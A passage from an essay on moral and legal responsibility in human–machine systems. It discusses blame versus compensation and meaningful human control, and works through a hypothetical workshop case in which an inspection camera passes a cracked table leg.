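If only people can have shares, the shares of h people in the loop add up to at most h(1 − Λ), so the division now fails once Λ is above 1 − 1/h. With one person, that threshold is 0, and any autonomy leaves part of the responsibility unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive a similar limit on people's combined share but don't use it in their theorem. Treating machines like people by giving them a share therefore hides this gap and makes accountability look easier than it is.

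The conflict between foreseeability and completeness is still serious, but it matters less once blame is separated from compensation. Blame should depend on what a person could foresee and avoid, and there is no fixed amount of it to divide. Some accidents are nobody's fault, and two people who jointly plan a robbery can each be fully to blame. Compensation does have to cover a fixed amount, the customer's medical bills, but the person who pays doesn't need to have foreseen the accident. Legal systems often make employers pay for their employees' mistakes, and make manufacturers pay for defects without proof that anyone was careless. Someone can therefore be liable for the full cost of a workshop accident even when nobody is to blame for it.

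### Keeping control and responsibility together

Compensating the customer doesn't protect the fitter from unfair blame, and it may do little to prevent the next accident. Proposals for "meaningful human control" try to do both by changing the system before anything goes wrong. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, start from two conditions that Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven had proposed:

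- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people that matter in the circumstances.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have.

They explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury moves with the temperature and not with the humidity, so it tracks temperature. To find out which of people's reasons a system tracks, one can ask which changes in those reasons would change its behaviour. A system can track reasons without anyone holding the controls. For example, a robot arm that stops by itself when a hand is in the way tracks the reason for stopping.

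Both conditions leave room for argument. Somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant, and the owner's reasons for speed may conflict with the fitter's reasons for care. Tracing requires only one person with the right understanding, who may be an engineer in another country, so a system could meet that condition and still leave the fitter to take the blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore add more specific properties. One is that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. Another is that there should be explicit links between what the machine does and the actions of people who know they are responsible for it.

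In *Agency in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zafari and Koeszegi (2022) give a similar rule, which they credit to Boos and colleagues, that users can be held accountable only if they can understand, predict and influence the work. Under this rule, we couldn't hold accountable a passenger who knows the brakes are failing and can predict the crash but can't prevent it, or a child who can move the arm by pressing a button but doesn't understand it.

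Zafari and Koeszegi also say that responsibility for harm always remains with the people who initiate or manage the collaboration, because they have authority over the machine at every step. This is hard to reconcile with the rule. A fitter who presses "start" each morning initiates the collaboration in one sense, but she didn't choose the robot arm, the software or the pace. In Zafari and Koeszegi's own study, people who watched videos of a person and a robot assembling a product disliked an unpredictable robot only if they felt that the person had little control. Legal or organisational authority over a machine does not replace that kind of control.

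The rule has to cover what somebody in a given job should have found out, as well as what they understand. Otherwise, a manager who never reads the camera's manual could claim to answer for little because they understand little. A manager who takes control away from the fitter should also take on the responsibility that went with it. Awad and colleagues point out a related danger, that drivers might stop correcting a machine's mistakes so that the machine gets the blame, and looking away should not reduce the fitter's blame either.

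### The broken leg

Suppose the workshop's camera passes a cracked leg and the arm fits it. Three months later the leg gives way and a customer breaks her wrist. An investigator learns that the camera's maker set it to pass doubtful legs, because timber is expensive, and explained this in the manual. The manager read the manual, kept the setting and raised the daily quota. The higher quota left the fitter two seconds per leg to overrule the camera, and she saw only the word "accept".

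To test tracking, the investigator can ask what would have changed the camera's decisions. The maker would have chosen a stricter setting if timber had been cheaper, but nothing would have changed if the tables had been going to a nursery school. The system tracked the price of timber but not the safety of the people who would use the tables.

The workshop did meet the tracing condition. The manager had read about the setting and knew that people would lean on the tables, so at least one person was in a position to understand both the technical facts and what was at stake. The workshop still sold a dangerous table, which is why neither condition is enough alone.

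The rule about understanding, predicting and influencing helps to decide who should answer for what.

| | Understood | Could predict | Could influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitter | That cracked legs break, but not how the camera was set | Very little about any particular leg | Two seconds per leg |
| Manager | The setting and the quota | That more cracked legs would get through | Both the setting and the quota |
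| Camera's maker | The setting | Roughly how many cracks the camera would miss | The setting and the warning in the manual |

The manager has the most to answer for. The maker did warn its customers, but it should explain why it chose that setting for a product that people would use to check furniture. The fitter should tell the investigator what she saw and how long she had, but she doesn't deserve blame for missing the crack. If the owner dismissed her and kept the setting and the quota, she would be a moral crumple zone, and the next cracked leg would get through in the same way.

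Different facts would change the verdict. If she had noticed the crack and accepted the leg to earn a bonus, she would be to blame for that leg, and the manager would be just as much to blame for the setting and the quota. If she had refused the leg and the software had assigned it to the arm anyway, she would have done her part, and the people who let the software override refusals would have to explain why.

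Or suppose the camera was strict, the fitter had plenty of time, and the leg broke because of a flaw inside the wood that no reasonable inspection would have found. Then nobody may be to blame, but the customer still has a broken wrist. The owner sold the table and took the profit, so the owner is the obvious person to pay for the injury, explain what happened and warn anyone else who has a table from the same batch.
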